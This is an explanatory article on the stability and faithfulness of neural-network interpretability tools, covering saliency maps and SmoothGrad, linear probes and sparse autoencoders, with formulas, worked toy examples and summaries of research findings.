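# Stability and faithfulness of explanations in neural network interpretability

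## What stability and faithfulness mean for saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Anyone with a network's weights can read them all, but a large model has billions of weights and no single one means much. Researchers therefore use tools that reduce the network to something a person can understand, such as a map of the pixels that mattered, a direction inside the network that tracks some property, a dictionary of recurring patterns in its activity, or a circuit (a sub-network that accounts for one behavior). The output of such a tool is called an explanation.

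Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as faint noise in an image or the seed that fixes the random choices in a training run. Many interpretability tools produce unstable explanations. Researchers have several ways to make them more stable, but disagree about what this achieves. Some hold that a more stable explanation is usually more faithful, others that stabilizing an explanation changes what it describes, and others that researchers should change the model itself. Measuring stability alone cannot settle this. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a tool that returned the same explanation for every input, however wrong, would score as perfectly stable.

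Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected the formulas that papers use for properties of explanations and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. Most authors use fidelity as a synonym for faithfulness.

An explanation also has a target, the thing it has to be true of. The target can be one model at one input, one model over a region of inputs, or all models trained the same way. Papers often don't state the target, and a good part of the disagreement about stability is really about which target is meant.

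### The three tools

A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its influence on the output. The basic version is the input gradient. Write x for the input, with entries x₁ to x_d, and f(x) for the number under study, usually the score that a classifier assigns to one class. The map is then

φ(x) = ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d).

Each entry is a slope, the rate at which the score rises for a very small increase in that pixel. Some authors keep the sign and others take the absolute value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that an input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the function is flat at that point. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) has slope 0 at x = 2, yet setting x to 0 would drop the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad, a widely used method for making the gradient more stable, averages it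 over many noisy copies of the input.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that pass between its layers. With h for an activation vector, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the rest. People then report the probe's accuracy on fresh examples, or the direction of w, or both.

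A probe's accuracy can be stable even when its direction is mostly noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits one probe per moral category, from 32 training pairs (64 examples), to activations with 2,048 dimensions. Any vector at right angles to all 64 activations can be added to the probe's direction without changing any training prediction, and there are at least 1,984 independent vectors like this. The study tests the direction's stability with a bootstrap. It draws 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, retrains the probe each time, and takes the cosine similarity between each new direction and the original one. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.) The study counts a direction as stable if the average similarity is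 above 0.8.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent, with a direction and an activation. The motive, as Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe it, is that single neurons often fire in unrelated contexts, and researchers hope that latents will be easier to read. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

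z = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W and D are matrices, and each column of D is the direction of one latent. A standard training loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of the latent activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active, at some cost to what the SAE can rebuild. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations. The usual quality score is explained variance,

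1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over activations and h̄ is their mean. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the mean every time gives 0.

The plain gradient requires no training of its own, so it is always the same for a given model and input. Fitting a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights is a convex problem with one best solution, so the probe's seed hardly matters, though its data matter a lot. The SAE loss is not convex and has many local optima, which Paulo and Belrose blame for the differences they found between SAEs trained on identical data.

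### What can change

A claim of stability is incomplete until it says what changed and what stayed fixed. There are four main candidates.

- **The input.** The experimenter nudges the image or the prompt and keeps the model and the tool as they were. Subhash and colleagues treat this as the most common meaning of sensitivity.
- **The model's training seed or data.** The experimenter trains the model again and explains the same input. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two disjoint halves of the ImageNet image collection and compared the resulting maps for one test image.
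- **The tool's seed or data.** The model stays put and the experimenter fits the probe or the SAE again. The bootstrap of the moral probes varies the tool's data, while Paulo and Belrose varied only the seed and showed each SAE the same data in the same order.
- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings that the user picks by hand, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, the weight penalty in a probe, or the size of an SAE's dictionary.

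Stability to one of these does not imply stability to another, as two toy examples show. Suppose every training run yields a linear model, but with different coefficients each time. Each model's gradient is then the same at every input, but any two models have different gradients everywhere. Now suppose every run yields exactly f(x) = x². Retraining then changes nothing, but the gradient, 2x, varies with the input. Ye and Farnia likewise note of their own results that stability to the training data does not imply that a map will withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to the input.

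Real experiments can be harder to classify. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the SAE's initial weights and the sample of data it sees, so comparing two seeds varies both at once. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) trains five dictionaries with different seeds for each of seven model families, but all five start from the same initial directions. The matched directions agree fairly well, with average cosines between 0.66 and 0.77. The runs moved far from their shared start (their cosine with it is only about 0.3), so it doesn't fully explain the agreement. Whether runs from independent starts would agree remains open, as the paper notes. Paulo and Belrose report a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Its makers initialized every SAE with the same seed, which probably helped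 a separate team find close matches between SAEs on neighboring layers.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explicitly distinguish how data and method affect circuits. They use "variance" for how much a circuit changes when they resample the dataset, which they did 100 times, and "robustness" for how it responds to choices of method, such as averaging scores by the mean or the median. Circuits for the same behavior in the same model differed widely under nearly every kind of variation they tried.

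Some changes to a model should alter an explanation of it. If replacing the model's learned weights with random ones leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map cannot have depended on what the model learned.

### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put numbers on both properties for saliency maps. To compute infidelity, pick a distribution of changes I to the input. For each change, the model's output drops by some actual amount, f(x) − f(x − I). The explanation implies a drop too: multiply each entry of I by the score for that entry and add up. Infidelity is the mean squared gap,

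infidelity = E[(I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

and lower is better. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A linear function shows that two explanations can have the same max-sensitivity but different infidelity. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, and let I be a unit change to one coordinate at a time, each equally likely. The actual drops in f are 3 and 1. The gradient, (3, 1), implies the same drops, so its infidelity is 0. The constant explanation (1, 1) implies drops of 1 and 1, so its errors are 2 and 0 and its infidelity is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Both explanations are the same at every input, so both have a max-sensitivity of 0. Measuring only stability would therefore not distinguish the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one. There is also no trade-off between stability and faithfulness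 here, since the gradient has the best possible score, 0, on both measures.

Stability and faithfulness are in tension only where the gradient changes. For f = x₁², the slope is 2x₁, which changes by up to 2r within a distance r of any point. The gradient's max-sensitivity is therefore 2r, which reflects a real change in the function's slope. If the perturbation I is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the gradient's prediction of the drop in f is off by exactly 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1 at every input. A constant explanation of 2 has a max-sensitivity of 0, but its infidelity is (2 − 2x₁)² + 1. At x₁ = 1, where the true slope is 2, this is 1, the same as the gradient's, but at x₁ = 3 it is 17.

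Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own program, that some explanations vary because the model does, and that forcing these to be stable can push them toward an uninformative constant. Laugel and colleagues add that it is often unclear from the outside whether an explanation changes because the tool is fragile or because the model's decision boundary really bends. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use stability as a quality check, because the check penalizes both kinds of change.

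Infidelity also depends on the choice of I. At x = 2, the function min(x, 1) is flat, so its gradient is 0. That is exactly right for tiny steps, so infidelity is 0. If I is instead the whole distance back to zero, the gradient implies no drop but the output falls by 1, so infidelity is 1 for the same map and model. Yeh and colleagues prove that for one-coordinate steps the best possible explanation approaches the gradient as the steps shrink, and that other well-known methods are best for other perturbations. Subhash and colleagues observe that the gradient can be exact over steps of every size only if the function has no curvature.

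Max-sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score in a map halves its max-sensitivity without changing the ranking of pixels. Because it takes a maximum, a single unusual nearby point can determine its value, so some researchers prefer the average change. Others divide the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. This ratio can grow without limit in a ReLU network, because the gradient can jump between neighboring points, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do.

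### How to compare two SAE dictionaries

Two saliency maps of the same image can be compared pixel by pixel, but the latents of two SAEs have no shared order. Shuffling an SAE's latents, along with their encoder and decoder entries, does not change the function it computes. A comparison of two SAEs therefore has to pair up their latents first, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions.

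The simplest rule, nearest match, pairs each latent in dictionary A with the most similar latent in dictionary B, but several latents in A may be paired with the same latent in B. One-to-one matching prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose latents a₁ and a₂ in A have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with b₁, and of 0.2 and 0.3 with b₂. The nearest match pairs both with b₁, for an average of 0.85, so both latents appear to have a close counterpart in B. The one-to-one match pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, and the average falls to 0.6 because B has only one good counterpart for the two latents. The gap was small in the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose studied, where most latents got the same partner under both rules.

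Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By that rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The percentage of latents that match across seeds means little without the dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies a 0.7 threshold to an SAE with only 15 latents and finds that 93.3% match on average. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the matched share falls from 91.8% at 512 latents to 54.5% at 32,768, but the largest SAE also keeps twice as many latents active, so width may not explain the whole drop. A single percentage also doesn't show which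 latents recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) scores each latent by the estimated probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE.

### Bias, variance and the choice of target

Suppose T is the true value of whatever an explanation is about, say the correct score for one pixel, and Ê is the score that the tool returns. Ê varies from run to run, or from sample to sample. Write the error as (Ê − E[Ê]) + (E[Ê] − T), square it and average. The cross term vanishes, because Ê − E[Ê] averages to zero, and this leaves

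E[(Ê − T)²] = (E[Ê] − T)² + E[(Ê − E[Ê])²].

The expected squared error is bias squared plus variance. For a whole map or direction the same identity holds, summed over its entries.

The variance term does not contain T, so anyone can estimate variance by rerunning the tool, without knowing the right answer. Estimating bias requires knowing T, which nobody does for most real networks. This is a large part of why stability is much easier to report than faithfulness.

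Stabilizing an explanation lowers the variance of its scores, but it reduces the expected squared error only if it adds less squared bias than the variance it removes. Suppose a tool returns scores with mean 6 and variance 4, and the true score is 6, so the expected squared error is 4. Halving every score, a crude form of shrinkage, lowers the variance to 1 but also lowers the mean to 3, so the error rises to 9 + 1 = 10. If the true score and the mean were both 1, with the variance still 4, halving the scores would cut the error from 4 to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

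Whether an explanation is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. For example, if three models that differ only in their seeds have gradients of 2, 4 and 9 at one pixel, the average is 5. This is an unbiased estimate of the mean gradient across such models, and it varies less than any single model's gradient. But it is off by 4 for the model whose gradient is 9, and averaging in more models will not bring it closer. The exact gradient of that model at that input has no variance, and it also has no bias if the target is the local slope, so averaging can only make the estimate worse.

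Ye and Farnia compare maps with two different targets. Their stability error compares a map with the average map over all possible training sets, whereas their "fidelity error" compares a smoothed map with the unsmoothed map of the same trained model. They find that smoothing improves stability and harms fidelity. The fidelity result shows that the smoothed map is further from that model's raw gradient, but not that it is less faithful to the model in every sense.

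Sometimes it is better to explain a model's behavior over a range of inputs than at one exact input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) studies a smoothed version of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input's features. Wider smoothing makes the scores steadier but less faithful to the model's behavior at the exact input, especially when the model is strongly nonlinear. But the paper gives the example of a person's weight, which changes over the day and which a poor scale may misreport. That person may not care about an explanation for one exact reading, and an explanation for the day's range of weights would be more useful. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues define a component's importance as its average causal effect over a distribution of inputs. They also find that the exact effect at single inputs varies a great deal, so a component with a steady average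 may matter a lot in some prompts and little in others.

### Competing definitions of faithfulness

Even with the target settled, researchers have no single test of faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight existing criteria in a common form and sorted them into three families. The first, which includes infidelity, tests whether the scores match or track changes in the model's output. The second tests whether disturbing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest changes the output. The third tests whether those inputs are enough on their own to keep the output high, or whether disturbing the other inputs leaves it unchanged.

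These criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues build a small model with four on-off inputs that outputs 20 when all four are on, and compare three explanations of that output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing an explanation's two top-ranked inputs, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those two inputs, so a small drop is good. They measure infidelity by removing one input at a time.

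| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The explanation with perfect infidelity ranks last on the other two, because its scores describe each input's effect alone and the model's output depends heavily on combinations of inputs.

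Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the criteria is simply mistaken. An explanation can be accurate only relative to a definite claim, and a list of scores does not by itself specify one. Their example is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which states the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives credit history and heavy use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. That is a defensible way to divide responsibility, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix would be better off hearing about the credit history or the heavy use, since correcting either one alone would remove all 4 points.

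The argument covers saliency-style scores and selected sets of inputs, and its common form leaves out tests that retrain or alter the model. A similar argument seems to apply to probes and SAEs. High probe accuracy is evidence that a property can be read from the activations along some direction, but it does not show that the model uses that direction, or uses the property at all. High explained variance is evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct most of what is in the activations, but the missing part may be what the model's next layer depends on.

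## The case that stable explanations are more faithful

If an interpretability tool gives two different answers when run twice on the same model, the model cannot be the source of the difference, because it did not change between runs. The difference must come from something incidental, such as the samples the tool drew or the point where its optimizer started. On this view, such variation carries no information about the model, and removing it makes the explanation more faithful to the model.

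If all runs share a bias b, and each varies independently with variance v, the average of n runs has an expected squared error of b² + v/n, so averaging never increases the expected error. With b = 0 and v = 4, going from one run to 16 cuts the error from 4 to 0.25. With b = 3 and the same variance, the error only falls from 13 to 9.25, although the average is just as stable as in the first case. The argument therefore holds only if the variation is noise and the shared bias is small.

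### SmoothGrad

For a fixed model, the plain gradient has no run-to-run noise and varies only with the input. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) argued that much of this variation is still noise. They proposed that an image classifier's gradients fluctuate sharply with small changes to the image. Training rewards correct outputs but does not require gradients to vary smoothly. The speckle in a typical gradient map may therefore come from local fluctuations that don't affect how the network classifies the image.

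For example, the function f(x) = 3x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line 3x, but its slope, 3 + 10 cos(1000x), varies between −7 and 13. The gradient at any one point is exact for an infinitesimal step but nearly useless for predicting the effect of a step of 0.5.

SmoothGrad averages the wiggles out:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the image x.
2. Compute the gradient map of the noisy copy.
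3. Repeat this n times and average the maps.

In symbols,

φ_SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where I is here the identity matrix. Smilkov and colleagues suggested a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little visible change beyond about 50 copies. In the example, with σ = 0.01, the average approaches 3 as n grows, though with 50 copies it will typically still be off by about 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the usual summary of why this works: the noise cancels and the main signal stays, at the price of a slightly less precise local answer.

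The 2017 evidence for this was weak. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation of the noise a conjecture, and they judged the maps by eye because nobody knew what the correct map was. They acknowledged that the noise might be faithful, since the network might rely on pixels scattered across the image. A map that looks more like the object in the photo is easier to read, but the network may be relying on other parts of the image.

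### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Yeh and colleagues gave the view a firmer basis by measuring infidelity. They proved that where an explanation varies much more than the model's output does, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. To see why, suppose that a particular change to the input has nearly the same effect at two neighboring points, but the maps at those points imply very different effects. If the implied effects differ by D and the real ones by δ, at least one map is off by (D − δ)/2 or more.

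Their toy example is a function of two inputs, a and b, that climbs in small folds and stays within 0.5 of the average (a + b)/2. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (20, 11.9), which makes b seem irrelevant, but (0, 1) at (20, 12.1), which makes b seem to be the only input that matters. Raising b by 4 raises the output by 2 at both points, while the two gradients imply rises of 0 and 4. Smoothing the gradient over a very large region gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which implies the correct rise of 2.

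This inference only runs one way, since a constant map never varies and can still be wrong everywhere.

Yeh and colleagues also worked out which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity. Infidelity is quadratic in the scores, so setting its derivative to zero gives

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

where I is again the random change to the input. This is ordinary least-squares regression of the drops in output on the changes that caused them, and it has a unique solution if the changes vary in every direction. Each drop equals I multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x, a quantity called the integrated gradient. So the best explanation is a weighted average of gradients taken around x.

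Take min(x, 1) at x = 2, and let I, the amount subtracted from x, be 1 or 2 with equal probability. The output drops by 0 or 1 respectively, so φ* = (1·0 + 2·1)/(1 + 4) = 0.4, with an infidelity of 0.1. The plain gradient is 0, with an infidelity of 0.5. If faithfulness means low infidelity over steps of some size, then finding the most faithful explanation involves some averaging. However, the weights in φ* come from the changes that the user wants to predict, and SmoothGrad's come from a noise level that the user picks.

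Most people smooth a map without computing φ*, and two theorems cover this case. They allow any explanation and any kernel, the weighting that decides how much each nearby point counts. The max-sensitivity of the smoothed map at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original map around x. For infidelity,

infidelity of the smoothed map at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original map around x.

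C₁ compares how much the real drops vary around x with the size of the explanation's errors. It is small if the function is steady and the explanation is not. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, which equals squared bias divided by the sum of squared bias and variance. It is small if the errors at neighboring points mostly cancel. Both are close to 0 for the wiggly line above with steps of 0.5, where smoothing removes nearly all the error.

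The bound guarantees an improvement only if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. This means at least 20% of the squared error has to cancel when C₁ = 0.01, and at least 80% when C₁ = 0.16. Yeh and colleagues require C₁ to be at most 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only for C₁ below 1/4, so the theorem gives no guarantee above that. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs, and a reviewer of their paper asked whether anyone could estimate them in practice.

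The theorem's bound is based on the average infidelity around x, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the infidelity at x itself. Where the two differ, a map that was unusually faithful at x could become less faithful and still satisfy the bound.

They computed both measures directly on handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photos (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. For SmoothGrad, they averaged the maps from 200 noisy copies of each image, with noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. They scaled all maps to the same length before measuring sensitivity, because shrinking the scores would otherwise lower the measured sensitivity. The last column gives results for maps computed to minimize infidelity.

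| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Map with lowest infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, infidelity | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, infidelity | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, max-sensitivity | 1.16 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet, infidelity | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

On MNIST, smoothing makes the gradient much more stable and much more faithful. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, and it shows that increasing stability does not always reduce faithfulness. Ye and Farnia found a trade-off between stability and closeness to the raw gradient, not faithfulness. The other datasets give weaker support. On ImageNet, smoothing halves max-sensitivity but barely changes infidelity, and the most faithful of the three maps is also the least stable.

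Yeh and colleagues then increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Max-sensitivity fell as the radius grew, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The same reviewer estimated from their curve that infidelity was lowest at a radius of about 1, which would make the radius of 0.2 used in the main experiments too small.

The function x³ at x = 0 shows why smoothing has a best radius. Its slope is 3x², and averaging this over a window from −r to r gives r². A perturbation of +1 or −1 moves the output by 1, so the right score is 1 and infidelity is (r² − 1)². Infidelity is therefore 1 without smoothing, 0 at r = 1 and 9 at r = 2. If the perturbations were ±0.1 instead, the best radius would be 0.1, so in this example the best radius equals the size of the perturbations.

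Something similar may explain the MNIST curve. The perturbation replaced the whole digit with a noisy blank, which is a very large change, so a wide window did well. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, noise with a radius of 1 is as large as a pixel's full range. Measuring how the network responds to small edits of a digit would probably require a much narrower window.

Lower infidelity also did not always help people. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. They asked 16 people to tell from a map which half of the image the model used. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, the level of guessing. Their accuracy was 88% with the map optimized to minimize infidelity, which had an infidelity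 of 0.

### Agreement between sparse autoencoders

The opening argument fits sparse autoencoders better than saliency maps, because retraining an autoencoder with only a different random seed produces a different dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat this inconsistency as a central problem and report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error.

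Most of the reasons Song and colleagues give for wanting SAEs to agree across training runs concern how research accumulates. If a latent appears in only one run, other teams cannot replicate a finding about it, and whoever trains the next SAE has to label the latents again. If a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary, outsiders cannot check the latents against the data, so recurrence across runs is one of the few signs they have that a latent is not an accident. Some critics reply that circuits matter more than individual latents. Song and colleagues answer that a circuit is hard to validate if its parts change with every run. These are good reasons to want agreement, but most of them would apply equally to a dictionary that recurs for the wrong reasons, so they do not show that stable dictionaries are more faithful.

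Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It is the average absolute cosine similarity of the n pairs of latents under the best one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |aᵢ · a′ⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖).

A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from order, scale and sign. Ignoring the sign can overstate the similarity between SAEs whose activations cannot be negative, because a latent in such an SAE cannot also represent the opposite direction.

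The theoretical link between stability and faithfulness comes from a uniqueness theorem about sparse codes. Suppose every activation vector is a combination of exactly k dictionary entries, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and no two such combinations give the same vector. Then, with enough suitable data, only one dictionary fits, up to order and scale. Two such SAEs would therefore learn the same dictionary, the one that generated the data. TopK SAEs come closest to these conditions.

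Real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. They do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and the theorem needs a great deal of data. As Song and colleagues state it, the theorem uses k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents, where k is the number active at once. That is 940,800 specially chosen examples for 16 latents with 3 active, and far more than any dataset holds for the 16,384 latents of a modest real SAE.

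Song and colleagues therefore tested the link on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They generated 50,000 vectors in 8 dimensions from 16 true features, 3 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents. TopK SAEs recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, computed like PW-MCC but against the true dictionary. Agreement between SAEs trained from five different seeds followed recovery closely throughout training and ended at about the same value.

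Standard SAEs, trained with a sparsity penalty, scored 0.63 for recovery, which may be little better than chance. In 8 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 16 random ones has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68, though one-to-one matching would lower this somewhat. A PW-MCC score is hard to judge without the number of dimensions.

Agreement tracked recovery less closely when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match the same true feature well, and different runs pick different ones. The recovery score also counts only the 80 best-matched latents, so the other 80 could be almost anything without lowering it, whereas agreement counts all 160. With 80 latents for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60. Agreement was below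 recovery in both cases, and Song and colleagues treat agreement as a practical lower bound on how much of the truth an SAE has found.

That bound held in data where the runs could agree only by recovering the true features. Those features were random directions, and Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAEs the correct k. Language data is less tidy, so runs could also agree on a latent that matches no true feature. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and are always active together with equal strength. An SAE can save a latent by learning their sum, and this advantage is the same in every run. If every run learned the sum, agreement on that latent would be 1, but its cosine similarity with either true feature would be only 0.71.

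On real activations, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, using 500 million tokens of text. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.80, while random directions in the model's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.15. But the researchers chose each SAE's settings by its PW-MCC across three runs, so the 0.80 comes from SAEs tuned for agreement. Paulo and Belrose found far less overlap, but the results don't conflict, because they counted only pairs above a threshold and PW-MCC is an average.

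Common latents matched much better than rare ones. The 33 most active had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners, against 0.51 for the 127 least active. This matters if the features that researchers most want to find are rare. Song and colleagues also used language models to describe each latent in a matched pair and to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 (83% of the total) had an average rating of 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. So high agreement in direction usually means agreement about what activates the latent, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

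Agreement has one practical advantage over reconstruction error for choosing k in a TopK SAE. Reconstruction error always improves as k grows, so researchers cannot use it to decide when to stop increasing k. In the synthetic experiments, both agreement and recovery were worse when k was much too small or much too large. A researcher who does not know the true k could look for the value with the highest agreement.

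### When agreement is evidence of truth

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that, for all of these tools, robust explanations should help researchers find causally faithful ones, meaning explanations that reflect the process by which the model reached its output. They reason that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior, but requiring an explanation to survive reruns and small perturbations eliminates some of them, and those left should have something in common.

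This filter's usefulness depends on how often false explanations pass it. Suppose a true explanation recurs in 90% of reruns. If a false one recurs in only 10%, a recurrence multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 9, but if a false one also recurs in 90%, the odds don't change. False explanations can easily recur that often because of something all the runs share. Dictionaries that start from the same initial directions may end up alike whatever the model contains, and SAEs with the same sparsity penalty may all merge the same two features. Reruns are therefore more informative if they vary whatever could produce the result on its own, such as the starting point, the data or the type of SAE.

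An explanation can be stable across samples and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form for "doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not be. Both explanations fit every sample of such data. A sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with another job, would distinguish them.

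Lee and colleagues conclude from this case that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they ask that a reproducible explanation also hold on inputs unlike the training data, which would rule out one of the two readings. This wider definition makes it more plausible that reproducible explanations are faithful, but largely because it includes a test of faithfulness.

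## The case that stabilizing an explanation changes what it describes

SmoothGrad averages a model's exact gradients at many different inputs. The result is the exact gradient of a different function, the model blurred with Gaussian noise, so critics conclude that a smoothed map explains something other than the model. Defenders describe the averaging as noise removal, but ordinary noise removal averages repeated measurements of one quantity.

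### The blurred model

Define the blurred model as

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

To compute it for an image, add noise to the image many times, run the model on every copy and average the outputs. The noise does not depend on x, so averaging and differentiating can change places:

∇f_σ(x) = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of noisy copies grows. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state the result as a proposition for any noise level. The blurred model is a surrogate, a smoother function that the explanation describes instead of the original.

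*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the average over a finite set of copies from its expected value. Adding copies brings the average closer to ∇f_σ, but only a smaller σ brings it closer to ∇f. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, call σ the method's crucial hyperparameter. The formula shows why, since σ determines which function is being explained.

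Take f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), a straight line with small ripples. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which is 6 at x = 0. Gaussian blurring shrinks a sine wave of frequency k by the factor e^(−k²σ²/2), so here

f_σ(x) = x + 0.1 e^(−1250σ²) sin(50x).

With σ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.000004, so the surrogate is practically the line x and SmoothGrad gives a slope of 1. The table compares predictions for steps of three sizes and includes a version of SmoothGrad with less noise.

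| Step from x = 0 | True change in f | Gradient (slope 6) | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.034 (slope 2.2) | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.022 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.30 | 0.109 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 6 | 2.2 | 1 |

Each explanation is close for one step size and poor for the others. Which one is faithful depends on how large a change the user wants to predict.

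Smoothing can also produce identical explanations for models that behave differently. At x = 0, the function x − 0.1 sin(50x) has a slope of −4, and increasing x by 0.01 lowers its value by 0.038. The same step raises x + 0.1 sin(50x) by 0.058. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives 1 for both functions, so someone using it to predict the effect of this step would get the direction wrong for the first.

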